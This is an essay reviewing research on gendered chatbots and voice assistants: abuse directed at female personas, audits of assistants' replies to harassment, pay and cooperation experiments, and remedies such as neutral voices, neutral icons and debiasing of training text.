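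Users swore at the female chatbots more than at the male ones, gave them more sexual attention, both open and implied, and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. A chatbot's gender affected how people spoke to it more than what they talked about. Users were also less inhibited with chatbots that had a gender, as Brahnam and De Angeli note, so the problem isn't limited to female ones.

Logs have an advantage over ratings because they record what people typed when they weren't answering a researcher's questions. But if visitors could choose their chatbot, those who wanted sexual talk may have picked a female one. In that case, the female characters would attract such users without making anyone else more abusive. The chatbots may also have differed in ways other than gender. With only three visible characters of each sex, one very provocative character could change the result.

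A University of Technology Sydney article, *Most AI assistants are feminine and its fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), gives more precise figures. It states that 18 per cent of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10 per cent for a male one and 2 per cent for a robot. It credits "one 2023 experiment" without naming it. The comparison resembles Brahnam and De Angeli's, so the figures may come from their study with the wrong date, but this is a guess. The figures shouldn't count as additional evidence until someone identifies their source.

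### How common is abuse?

Most conversations with chatbots may contain no abuse, even if female chatbots receive more of it than male ones. Tysome reported in Times Higher Education that De Angeli found 11 per cent of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky were pornographic, although the program itself avoided sexual terms. In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) estimated a lower rate of about 4 per cent from 360,000 conversations. Their data came from a competition in which university teams built chatbots for customers in the United States to talk to. They searched for keywords, and a check of 1,000 conversations suggested that their filter missed about 22 per cent of offensive language.

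UNESCO's 2019 report on voice assistants, as quoted in The Hustle, gave a similar figure from industry. Robin Labs, which develops assistants for drivers, found that at least 5 per cent of interactions were unambiguously sexually explicit.

These rates aren't directly comparable, because some are shares of conversations and others are shares of interactions. Suppose that one message in 200 is sexual and that such messages occur at random. About 2.5 per cent of five-message conversations would contain at least one, compared with 9.5 per cent of twenty-message conversations. A chatbot that people talk to for longer could therefore seem to attract more abuse even if the rate per message were the same.

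Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, note that Apple, Amazon and Google don't release users' conversations with their assistants. Outsiders therefore can't measure how often people insult Siri or Alexa in ordinary use. Lima and Morisseau go too far when they write that there is no direct evidence of such insults, since the competition recorded real customers. But those customers were talking to chatbots built for open-ended conversation, and people who ask an assistant to set a timer may behave differently.

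The words alone don't show why people used them. Lima and Morisseau suggest that some insults are playful or a way to release tension. According to the New Statesman, the Heriot-Watt University team behind one of the competition's chatbots found that some abuse came from frustration when the software failed. But the team also saw severe gender-based abuse of the chatbot's female persona. Some users were abusive before anything had gone wrong, which frustration can't explain, although they might have been joking.

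### Cooperation and exploitation

People can also treat a female agent differently without being rude to it. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) tested this with 402 people who played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains most by defecting while the other cooperates.

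Participants saw a label identifying their partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or having no gender identity. They chose whether to cooperate or defect and predicted what their partner would choose. The researchers called defection exploitation when the participant expected the partner to cooperate. Participants who expected their partner to defect might have defected only to protect themselves.

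The table combines human and AI partners. The last two columns follow from percentages in the paper.

| Partner's label | Cooperated | Defected, expecting cooperation | Defected, expecting defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 20.1% | 21.3% |
| Male | 39.7% | 11.1% | 49.2% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| No gender identity | 48.6% | 18.9% | 32.5% |

Participants in this study cooperated most with bots labelled female, which the usual summary, that people exploited these bots, leaves out. Among AI partners, the cooperation rate was 55.0 per cent for female bots and 40.3 per cent for male ones. The claim about exploitation concerns participants who defected. Of those who defected against a female partner, 48.6 per cent expected her to cooperate, compared with 18.4 per cent of those who defected against a male partner. This share was highest for female bots.

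The difference seems to come from what participants expected. Adding up the paper's figures shows that about 73 per cent expected a female partner to cooperate, but only 40 per cent expected a male partner to. In both cases, about 28 per cent of those who expected cooperation defected. Participants therefore exploited female partners nearly twice as often as male ones because they trusted them more often, not because they were more willing to exploit a partner they trusted. This greater trust in female partners fits the stereotype of women as warm.

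This calculation may not hold for bots alone, because participants were generally more exploitative towards AI than towards humans. Of those who defected against a bot, 40.6 per cent expected it to cooperate, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who defected against a human. The participants also saw only a label and never talked with the bots, so the game doesn't show how they would behave after a conversation with Emma.

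### Paying an assistant

Participants paid a female AI agent less than a male one in an experiment from the University of Limerick, which news outlets reported in October 2026. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes how 189 people completed office tasks in virtual reality with the help of AI assistants: a text chatbot, a desktop robot and two human-like characters called Johan and Johanna. Both characters ran on GPT-4, according to *Ljudje bi za »moško« umetno inteligenco plačali več kot za »žensko«*, a report in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor. After the tasks, participants divided real money between themselves and the assistants.

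Landymore reports that Johanna received 10.25 per cent less than Johan for the same work, while Bhutia, in *AI Gender Bias*, reports that Johan received 10.25 per cent more than Johanna. If Johan got €10, Johanna got €8.98 on the first account and €9.07 on the second. Participants also found Johan more human-like, and Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) adds that people tended to trust male-presenting agents more.

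Participants said that the assistant's gender didn't matter to them and that they preferred clearly non-human AI, but they paid the human-like assistants more than the chatbot and the robot. A survey alone would therefore have been misleading about their behavior.

It is less clear that gender caused the gap between Johan and Johanna, because comparing one male and one female character can't separate gender from other differences in how the two looked or sounded. Testing several characters of each sex would help. An AI assistant also has no use for money, so participants may have treated the payment more as a rating of its work, or a cost to themselves, than as a wage.

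The results of the two experiments could both be right. The game depended on whether a partner would cooperate, which people may associate with warmth. The office task was about what an assistant's work was worth, which has more to do with competence. A stereotype of women as warm but less competent would lead people to cooperate more with female agents but set lower pay for them. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

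### How assistants answered harassment

Journalists did much to draw public attention to chatbots' replies. In February 2017, Leah Fessler of Quartz sent sexually harassing messages to Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home. The assistants often played along and very rarely objected.

Cercas Curry and Rieser expanded the test in 2018. They based 35 prompts on real messages from the competition and sorted them into four groups: questions about gender and sexuality, sexualised comments, sexualised insults, and sexual requests or demands. They sent the prompts to a wider range of systems, repeated the insults to see whether the replies changed, and collected 689 replies. Two researchers sorted the replies by type. The table shows the main patterns.

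| Type of system | Examples | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial assistants | Alexa, Siri, Google Home, Cortana | Said they didn't know, showed search results or made a joke |
| Chatbots with hand-written rules | ELIZA, A.L.I.C.E., Alley | Changed the subject or gave no answer; refused or objected more often than other types |
| Chatbots that learned from conversations | Cleverbot, NeuralConvo | Often made no sense; some replies seemed flirtatious or repeated insults back |
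| Chatbots for sexual conversation | Sophia69, Dr Love | Mostly flirted, but also insulted users and sometimes refused |

The commercial assistants generally went along with milder prompts and stopped engaging as the messages became more offensive. Siri was an exception and most often told users off for sexualised insults. Across all the systems, only about 6 per cent of replies were polite refusals, while 22 per cent were flirtatious. Most of the flirtatious replies came from chatbots built to flirt, so the 22 per cent figure doesn't reflect what an Alexa user would have heard.

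Cercas Curry and Rieser also trained a chatbot on 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages after filtering out profanity. It still gave replies that could sound flirtatious. When a user asked about the size of its breasts, for instance, it replied, "How about you ask me?" They concluded that the problem came from the way people read meaning into a reply, not from bias in the data.

They are right that context matters, because "Please tell me more about that!" is harmless after a remark about gardening and encouraging after one about pornography. But their experiment can't rule out bias in the data. Removing swear words leaves plenty of polite flirting and conversations in which people answer every remark with friendly interest, and a chatbot could learn either habit from them.

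Refusing may also evoke stereotypes. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite Brahnam's argument that a female persona can seem like a victim if it complies, a spiteful woman if it insults the user back, and an innocent if it doesn't understand. The same words from a robot might not suggest any of these characters.

### Which replies did people find appropriate?

The audit recorded how chatbots replied but not what people thought of the replies. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) ran a larger test that included people's ratings. They used 109 prompts to collect 2,441 replies in July and August 2018, and recruited 472 people online to rate them. Raters saw a prompt with four replies and judged how acceptable each would be in a work environment. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and left out replies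 that were ungrammatical or made no sense.

| Type of reply | Example or description | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.480 |
| No answer | The system stays silent | 0.445 |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime", after a request to talk dirty | 0.429 |
| Not knowing | "I don't understand." | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.423 |
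| Changing the subject | "We were discussing you, not me." | 0.414 |
| Playing along | Answers the question directly | 0.408 |
| Humorous refusal | "You got the wrong type of assistant." | 0.406 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | "I'm still figuring that out." | 0.401 |
| Search results | Offers to search the web | 0.391 |
| Flirting | A suggestive or encouraging reply | 0.344 |
| Retaliation | Insults the user back | 0.341 |

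Polite refusal was rated highest and flirting and retaliation lowest, but the ratings overlapped heavily. The gap between the best and worst types was 0.14, while the ratings within each type had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. Many of the middle types didn't differ significantly, so their exact order means little.

The low rating for flirting also partly reflects how the researchers selected raters. To remove careless or malicious raters, they excluded anyone who usually gave high ratings to sexual replies from the adult chatbots. This probably caught people clicking at random, but it would also have removed anyone who sincerely thought such replies were acceptable, so the ratings can't measure how common that view is.

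Raters preferred different replies depending on what the user had said. For sexual requests and demands, they rated avoiding a direct answer (0.483) above politely refusing (0.465). For insults, telling the user off ranked third, behind polite refusal and silence. Jokes ranked second as replies to questions about gender or sexuality but eighth as replies to sexualised comments.

Ratings also varied with age. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average of 0.308, their lowest score for any type of reply, while the younger groups all rated jokes above 0.42. Those aged 18 to 24 were less satisfied than older raters when a system claimed not to know the answer. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, but with only 130 men and 60 women, the comparison could have missed small differences.

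Alley, a chatbot for people learning English, scored highest, and 31 per cent of its replies were polite refusals. The commercial assistants refused politely much less often, from 17 per cent for Cortana to 2 per cent for Alexa. The chatbot trained on profanity-free Reddit messages scored 0.379, the same as two of the chatbots built for sexual conversation.

A chatbot's voice may affect how people receive even a good reply. UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias*, a summary of later research for the British public research funder, reports that people generally gave lower ratings to responses from agents with female voices. This may be because people find it less acceptable for women to object to abuse. If so, Emma's polite refusal could seem less appropriate than the same refusal from a male chatbot, and a company that copied the highest-rated replies might get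 lower ratings than it expected.

These ratings came from people reading someone else's conversation. A reply they consider appropriate won't necessarily stop the person who sent the insult, because that person may enjoy being told off.

### UNESCO's criticism and the companies' changes

UNESCO's 2019 report took its title, *I'd Blush If I Could*, from Siri's reply to a user who had called it a sexist name. By then Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", but UNESCO argued that Siri had remained submissive towards gendered abuse since its release in 2011. More broadly, UNESCO argued that coy or obliging replies in a woman's voice reinforce the idea that women should be subservient.

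The people who rated replies in 2018 objected less than UNESCO did to this kind of answer. They gave claiming not to know a score of 0.429, slightly above telling the user off. But they were judging whether a reply was acceptable at work. UNESCO was asking what it implied about women, and a flat reply can be polite but still leave the insult unchallenged.

Lima and Morisseau describe a petition from before the report in which more than 150,000 people asked Apple and Amazon to have their assistants object to sexual harassment. The companies made their assistants' replies more assertive. Amazon also added to its guidelines that Alexa had no gender, but Abercrombie and colleagues found that users still mostly called it "she".

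Some later changes were optional features. In 2022, Unilever's beauty brand Lux released one for Alexa and Google Assistant that answered sexist insults with insults, the type of reply that had scored lowest in the 2019 study. In March 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released another for Alexa that explained why a remark was sexist and gave figures on the harm verbal abuse does to women. These features seem unlikely to reach people who enjoy insulting Alexa, since users have to choose to use them.

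According to the UTS article, many developers still rely on evasive stock replies, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure what you meant by that question," but the article doesn't present a test of current assistants. The Quartz and Heriot-Watt audits date from 2017 and 2018, before ChatGPT, so they don't show how a chatbot built on a 2026 language model would respond.

Repeating the audits would also take more work now, because language models' replies vary much more. In the 2019 study, each system gave an average of 1.3 different replies per prompt, even after repeated attempts.

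### Does it change how people treat women?

The most serious worry about permissive replies is that users will come to treat real women the same way. Cercas Curry and Rieser give this as a reason to discourage harassment of chatbots. They cite evidence that people behave socially towards machines, and reports of children learning bad manners from voice assistants. The UTS article makes the stronger claim that abusive exchanges teach users that it is acceptable to insult and sexualise "her".

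This could happen in several ways. A user might get into the habit of giving rude orders to a female voice. A child who hears a parent insult Alexa might conclude that this is how people talk to women. The chatbot's reply could also have an effect, because users may take it as a sign of what the company considers normal. Lima and Morisseau find the last two more plausible than the first. They think a private exchange with a machine isn't an obvious way to learn a social norm, whereas bystanders may take a sexist insult to be about women generally.

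Lima and Morisseau cite a 2013 experiment in which men with more hostile sexist attitudes were more likely to defend existing gender inequality after exposure to sexist humour. This suggests that a joking reply to harassment could reinforce the views of users who are already sexist. But the experiment measured only beliefs, shortly after exposure to jokes about women, so it doesn't show how weeks of talking to a chatbot would affect behaviour.

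Evidence about machines is mixed. In a 2008 study of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky, De Angeli and Brahnam found that users insulted it more often and more aggressively than people insult one another. They concluded that users knew their words were harmless and treated the chatbot as something between an object and a person. If users distinguish chatbots from people in this way, they may not behave the same way towards women.

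A 2018 study by Strait and colleagues found that people who were abusive towards robots were also more often abusive in their tweets. The researchers attributed this to some people being more antisocial than others.

Such a correlation could be misleading, because it can appear even when talking to a chatbot changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are hostile. Each hostile user has a 50 per cent chance of insulting a chatbot and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of insulting a woman online. For the other 900, each chance is 2 per cent. About 37 per cent of those who insult the chatbot will also insult a woman, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else.

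To find out whether permissive replies cause harm, researchers would have to randomly assign users to a chatbot that plays along or one that refuses, then measure how they treat real women over the following months. They would also need male versions of both chatbots to see whether any effect depends on the persona's gender. Lima and Morisseau also call for controlled experiments and long-term studies. They compare the debate to the one about violent video games, where researchers have largely revised early claims about harm.

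Such a study would have to be large, because most people don't harass anyone in a given month. If 5 per cent of people using the refusing chatbot harassed a woman online during the study and 6 per cent of those using the permissive one did, researchers would need roughly 8,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That difference would be hard to detect in a university laboratory, but among a hundred million users it would mean a million more people harassing women.

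## Which remedies have been tested, and what do they achieve?

Removing gender stereotypes from a chatbot could make it less appealing to users who share them. In *Gendered AI in banking services*, 420 people judged either a male or a female financial chatbot. Those who saw the male chatbot considered it more competent and were more willing to consult it. A bank therefore has a commercial reason to make its chatbot male, even if that strengthens customers' belief that men understand money better than women.

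Fossa and Sucameli (2022), in *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents*, call this strategy "bias alignment" and ask whether it is ethical. Their main worry, which they call the feedback hypothesis, is that if people apply their beliefs about women and men to machines, using the machines may strengthen those beliefs about people. They imagine a company where white men aged 55 to 65 hold 80 per cent of the senior positions and tend to think of secretaries as women. A female software secretary would fit in easily, but it would confirm that association every day, which could make it harder for women to become executives.

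Fossa and Sucameli knew of no hard evidence for the hypothesis. Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since found some support for it, but only among conservative women.

### Should designers use stereotypes at all?

One possible answer is that designers may use whatever stereotypes work, because a chatbot only reflects beliefs that society already holds. On this view, blaming the designer is like blaming a mirror for an unflattering reflection. Fossa and Sucameli reply that the comparison works only if people influence machines and machines don't influence people, and that even a reflection affects how people see themselves. Their reply depends on the feedback hypothesis. But the defence also depends on matching stereotypes having a worthwhile benefit, and the experiments on gender and task give mixed evidence of one.

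The opposite remedy is to ban all gender cues. This rule is clear and would avoid the risk, but Fossa and Sucameli doubt that anyone could follow it. A task can suggest a gender by itself, so users may think of a car repair chatbot as a man even if it has no name or face. Fossa and Sucameli also expect users to reject an agent with no gender cues as cold and artificial, and knew of no study in which such an agent did as well as a gendered one. The experiment by Baxter and colleagues weakens this second objection, because the non-gendered chatbot had the highest average satisfaction in both banking and car repair, although each group had only 20 people.

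Fossa and Sucameli prefer a compromise that allows gender cues unless they spread a discriminatory view of women or men. A female agent for customers of a women's sauna would probably be acceptable, but they object to Cyberella, an animated presenter with a short skirt and high heels. Deciding who should judge the cases in between is difficult. A company's own ethics committee may be too lenient, and a public body that reviewed every agent could slow companies down in a fast-moving market.

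A more ambitious remedy uses gender cues to challenge stereotypes, for example by giving executives a male software secretary. Fossa and Sucameli are sympathetic but cautious, because users might reject an agent that defies their expectations, and because a company that quietly tries to improve its customers' morals is being paternalistic. They would consider this approach only if the company told users about it and targeted prejudices widely recognised as wrong.

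### Rewriting the script

The compromise is easiest to apply to a hand-written reply. A writer could change Emma's answer to Sarah's router question as follows:

| Original reply | Rewritten reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The steps for restarting the router | The same steps | They answer the question |
| "I'm hopeless with gadgets, so I leave this sort of thing to my husband." | "Please note whether it only drops in the evening, because that helps us find the fault." | The new sentence is true and relevant |
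| "Maybe yours could take a look?" | "If it still drops tonight, I can book an engineer." | The offer doesn't depend on the user's gender or marriage |

The new version is still friendly. Cassell and Bickmore's preliminary results with their animated estate agent suggest that remarks outside the immediate task can make an agent seem more competent. A writer therefore need only remove small talk that invents a life for the agent or makes assumptions about the user's life.

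A change to a stored script reaches every customer at once and can also fix other faults. For example, if the writer deletes both rules that send the line about the husband, the widow who wants to close her husband's account will get the condolences instead.

The writer also needs an answer for customers who ask whether Emma is married. "No, I'm a computer program that answers questions for this company" is true and short. If the website shows a picture of a blonde woman, Emma can explain that the company chose the picture. Such answers meet Brahnam's standard of truthfulness, but they may not change how users think of the agent. One of Siri's stored replies is "Animals and French nouns have genders. I do not." Abercrombie and colleagues found that Reddit users mostly called Siri "she" anyway. In *Hearing Ambiguity* (2025), De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues argue that denying a gender is not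 enough when the name and other features still suggest one.

Writers can also change how an agent refers to other people. German has masculine and feminine forms for many kinds of people, such as students and doctors, and speakers have traditionally used the masculine plural for mixed groups. Gender-sensitive German uses forms that explicitly include women or avoid gender. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* tested such language in a chatbot that discussed learning strategies with students. The 180 participants, students at a German university, rated the chatbot as more competent, trustworthy, credible and empathetic when it used gender-sensitive language. Students may welcome such language more than a broadband company's customers would, so the company should test it before relying on this result.

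### Neutral faces and names

The broadband company could also replace Emma's name and picture with a neutral name and an abstract icon. An online experiment with 1,064 people suggests that customers would not mind the icon. Participants used a working prototype of a bank's chatbot for simple tasks, such as asking about opening hours. Some saw a human face of ambiguous gender and others saw an abstract icon. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they intended to use the chatbot. When participants could then choose from icons and male, female and ambiguous faces, most chose an abstract icon.

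If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, so the icon probably has no large disadvantage compared with an ambiguous face. It may still have one compared with a clearly male or female face, which the researchers didn't test. The experiment with 420 people compared male and female chatbots but didn't include a neutral one. A bank would need to compare male, female and neutral versions in one experiment to measure any disadvantage of neutrality.

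A neutral design can also fail to appeal to non-binary people, whom it seems most likely to help. Reina and colleagues expected non-binary participants to prefer neutral faces, but these participants rated masculine, feminine and neutral faces all lower than men and women did. The non-binary participants also scored lower on measures of sexist attitudes, and accounting for those scores removed or reduced the differences in ratings between the groups. Reina and colleagues suggest that non-binary people may identify more with a mixture of masculine and feminine features than with a lack of both. The researchers recommend varied faces that users can customise, but they didn't test any.

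Removing feminine cues may also lead users to perceive a chatbot as male. In the experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, ratings for neutral instructions were slightly masculine. A company that drops the name Emma should therefore ask users afterwards what gender they perceive.

### Ambiguous voices

Designers have tried to give voice assistants voices that don't sound clearly male or female. Pitch is the most obvious feature to change. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research in which men's voices average 100 to 120 hertz and women's 200 to 220, with an ambiguous range of roughly 145 to 165. Designers also have to adjust the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between men and women.

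Listeners can rate a voice as ambiguous on average without most of them hearing it that way. Two producers of Q, a voice made to sound genderless, reported that half of 4,500 listeners rated it as ambiguous, while the rest split evenly between male and female. In an experiment with 343 people, Mooshammer and Etzrodt also found an ambiguous average but a very wide range of ratings. The gender listeners associated with a topic affected the gender they heard, so the same voice could seem more male when it talked about a subject they considered masculine.

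Pictures can have a similar effect. Apple's Siri has a gender-neutral voice called Quinn, but *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) reports that listeners tended to hear it as female, especially when they also saw a woman's portrait.

There is some evidence that a gender-ambiguous voice can reduce stereotyping. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, 318 people judged a female, male or non-binary voice. They attributed feminine traits to the female voice but no stereotypical traits to the non-binary one, even though it sounded slightly male to them overall. They liked both the female and non-binary voices less than the male one, so an assistant that switched from the female voice to the non-binary one might not be liked much less.

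De Cet (2026), in *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, found a similar benefit in studies where people sketched or built robots to go with a voice. Ambiguous voices led to fewer clearly gendered robots, but people still tended to make robots masculine.

*Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) gives the strongest evidence of a drawback. In five studies with 3,684 adults, people rated products less favourably when an ambiguous voice described them than when a clearly male or female voice did. The researchers attribute this to unease with an unfamiliar voice and conclude that more exposure can overcome it. That is plausible, but a company that adopts such a voice now would face the unease first.

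Differences between ambiguous voices may matter just as much. De Cet, Seaborn and their colleagues played six ambiguous voices to 222 people in the United Kingdom, with equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people. On a scale from 0 to 6, average trust ranged from 3.7 for a voice called Sam to 5.3 for one called Fable. Fable also sounded by far the most human, and it was the only voice with a British accent, which British listeners may have preferred. A badly made ambiguous voice could therefore make ambiguous voices in general seem worse than they are.

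Non-binary listeners trusted the six voices less than men and women did. The researchers suggest that the voices may not have represented non-binary listeners well, or that these listeners judged such voices more critically. Yet developers had made Sam with help from non-binary and transgender people, and De Cet and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-binary listeners trusted Sam more than a masculine or feminine voice. The new experiment included no clearly gendered voices, so it can't show whether non-binary listeners would still trust Sam more than those.

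The label for a voice can also cause problems, because a mix of masculine and feminine acoustic features is not the same as a person's identity. De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026) offer guidelines on when to call a voice "queer" or "nonbinary" and when "ambiguous" may be better.

### Letting users choose

Letting users choose a chatbot's persona avoids the need to find one that suits everybody. In the bank experiment, participants who thought the chatbot's gender matched their preference were more willing to use it. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that offering a choice increases use, because people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely to say its gender matched their preference.

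Some users will choose a chatbot that fits the stereotype. In the same experiment, men preferred a female-looking chatbot more strongly than women did, and women were more open to ambiguous designs. A company that offered every option could still have many men giving orders to a woman's voice if most men chose a female assistant, but it would no longer be making that choice for everyone. Since many people never change a default, the company could avoid steering users by asking them to choose during setup, as Apple did with English-speaking Siri.

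Another option is to change the agent's appearance after each conversation. A customer might see an older man one day and a young woman the next, and so wouldn't come to associate customer service with either. None of these experiments tested this option, which might confuse returning customers.

### Balancing the training text

When a language model writes the replies, changing Emma's name and picture doesn't change the model's associations. Developers can try to weaken them with software that copies each gendered sentence in the training text and swaps the gendered words. For example, "The nurse said she was tired" gets a copy with "he". If 80 of 100 sentences about nurses use "she" and 20 use "he", the copies reverse those numbers, and the combined text has 100 of each. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would give each word a probability of 0.5.

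Dinan and colleagues tried this method and two others on a chatbot they trained on conversations from a fantasy game. They collected new conversations to give women a larger and better role, and they labelled training replies by the gendered words they contained so that they could control the balance of those words in the finished model's replies. The methods made the replies more balanced and worked best in combination.

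Swapping gendered words can make sentences false. A simple program will turn "She was pregnant with her second child" into a sentence about a pregnant man. It may also turn a warning to women about isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, into a warning that men could become pregnant. Developers can exclude such sentences, but they then have to decide which differences between women and men are real and relevant. A list of exclusions that covers pregnancy may still miss differences in symptoms or doses.

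The method also has limited effects. If the training text includes a receptionist who leaves repairs to her husband, swapping adds a male receptionist who leaves them to his wife. The model would then be as likely to write a helpless man as a helpless woman, but Sarah would still get an irrelevant remark about a marriage. Swapping "he" and "she" also doesn't help people who are neither women nor men.

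### Tuning, instructions and tests

Developers can correct a model with later training, without rebuilding its training text. They collect pairs of replies in which only one contains a stereotype, and train the model to prefer the other. Some stereotypes show only across many replies, so developers should also show raters groups of stories, or compare how the model replies to prompts that differ only in gender.

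OpenAI's comparison of its models before and after the last stage of training suggests that this kind of training can have large effects. That stage also served other purposes, so the comparison doesn't show how much a specific correction for gender would achieve.

A correction can also meet a target without solving the problem. The models that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, wrote about plenty of women but kept the stereotyped order of occupations. Or suppose a model advises men to ask for a salary of $150,000 and women to ask for $144,000. Training it to recommend $144,000 to both would remove the gap, but women would gain nothing and men would get worse advice. Developers therefore need to measure the quality of the advice as well as the difference between the groups.

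Avoiding gender can also make replies blander, like the generic stories about "a person" in the study by Gaba and colleagues. The study is only weak evidence that debiasing a model has this effect, because the researchers changed the prompts and not the model.

The easiest remedy is an instruction that the company adds to every conversation, such as "Don't claim to have a body or a family. Don't guess the user's gender. Give everyone the same technical steps." The company can write this in a minute and change it the next day without retraining the model, but it depends on the model following the instruction. The model may still infer a gender from the user's topics, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found.

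Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested a more direct correction for users who had stated their gender. They used their probes to push the numbers inside the model towards that gender, which reduced the influence of stereotyped topics. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents one over the internet usually doesn't have. It also makes the model rely on the user's gender, which is irrelevant to a question like Sarah's about her router.

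Whichever remedy a company uses, it should test the finished chatbot before release, with its persona and instructions in place. It can send paired prompts from Sarah and Daniel and compare the replies. A small test can easily miss a problem. If Emma told both users to ask someone else for help in about 10 per cent of replies, the company would need roughly 1,700 replies for each name to estimate the gap between the two rates to within 2 percentage points. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because the old instructions may work differently with the new one.

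### Do counter-stereotypes change readers' minds?

These remedies aim to stop an agent from expressing stereotypes. An agent could also argue against stereotypes, a more ambitious approach that Fossa and Sucameli discuss. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues tested whether such arguments affect readers. The texts imitated social media posts rather than chatbot conversations, but the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the counter-arguments.

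The researchers recruited adults in the United States and analysed the results of 1,247 of them. Each participant read ten short exchanges, in one of four versions:

| Group | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Control | Ten on neutral topics such as travel and pets |
| Stereotype | Five neutral; five with a stereotype about women and a non-committal response |
| Universal | Five neutral; five with a stereotype and a response that anyone can have the trait |
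| Facts | Five neutral; five with a stereotype and a response that gives facts against it |

One post claimed that women were dependent. The factual response was that women make up 47 per cent of the American workforce.

Participants then took an Implicit Association Test, in which they sorted names and words as quickly as they could. In one part, women's names shared a key with family words and men's names with career words. In another part, the pairing was reversed. The score is roughly

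*D* = (average time with reversed pairs − average time with stereotyped pairs) / standard deviation of the times

A higher score means a stronger association of women with family and men with careers. If someone took 150 milliseconds longer with the reversed pairs and the standard deviation was 300 milliseconds, the score would be 0.5. In the control group, women averaged 0.55 and men 0.42.

Neither kind of response significantly changed the average score. Yet participants gave the universal responses an average of 63 out of 100 for effectiveness at challenging stereotypes, and the factual ones 64. People who rated the responses as more effective did not have lower implicit bias (correlation −0.02). A company that tested such messages only by asking users whether they worked would therefore have got a misleadingly positive answer. Ratings of replies to harassment could mislead in the same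 way.

The responses didn't significantly reduce openly stated bias either, but that was already low, at 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. Because people may hide their views, the researchers also asked participants how many statements in a list they agreed with, and gave half of them a list with one extra statement about gender. If the extra statement raises the average from 2.00 to 2.42, about 42 per cent of people agree with it. By this method, about 42 per cent agreed that women are better caretakers than men, and 11 per cent that men are better leaders. Men who had read the universal responses showed more bias on this measure than men in the other groups.

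Results also seemed to vary with age. Among participants over 35, those who read the factual responses had lower implicit bias than the control group (p = 0.01). Among younger women, the same responses were associated with higher bias (p = 0.09). Kiritchenko and colleagues call both differences significant, although 0.09 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They also compared both kinds of response with the control group in eight groups (men, women, two age groups, and the four combinations of sex and age). That makes 16 comparisons, and one or two could easily fall below 0.10 by chance. The idea that counter-stereotypes reduce bias in older readers but increase it in younger women should be tested again before companies design chatbots around it.

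The lack of an overall effect doesn't prove that counter-stereotypes are useless. With about 310 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Participants read only five counter-arguments, and the researchers suggest that longer or repeated exposure might do more. The test also measured associations with family and careers. Most of the posts were about other topics, such as driving, science and emotional stability, so a reader could have changed their mind about women drivers without getting a different score.

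Some responses were also poor arguments. The universal response to the claim that women are bad at science was an objection to the stereotype that people who struggle with science are "inherently bad at it", which is hardly an answer to the claim. The researchers didn't check whether the factual responses were true.

A chatbot usually has an easier option than the people replying to these posts. Nobody had made a sexist claim when Sarah asked about her router, so Emma can give her the instructions without arguing that women can fix routers, and offer an engineer if the instructions don't work.
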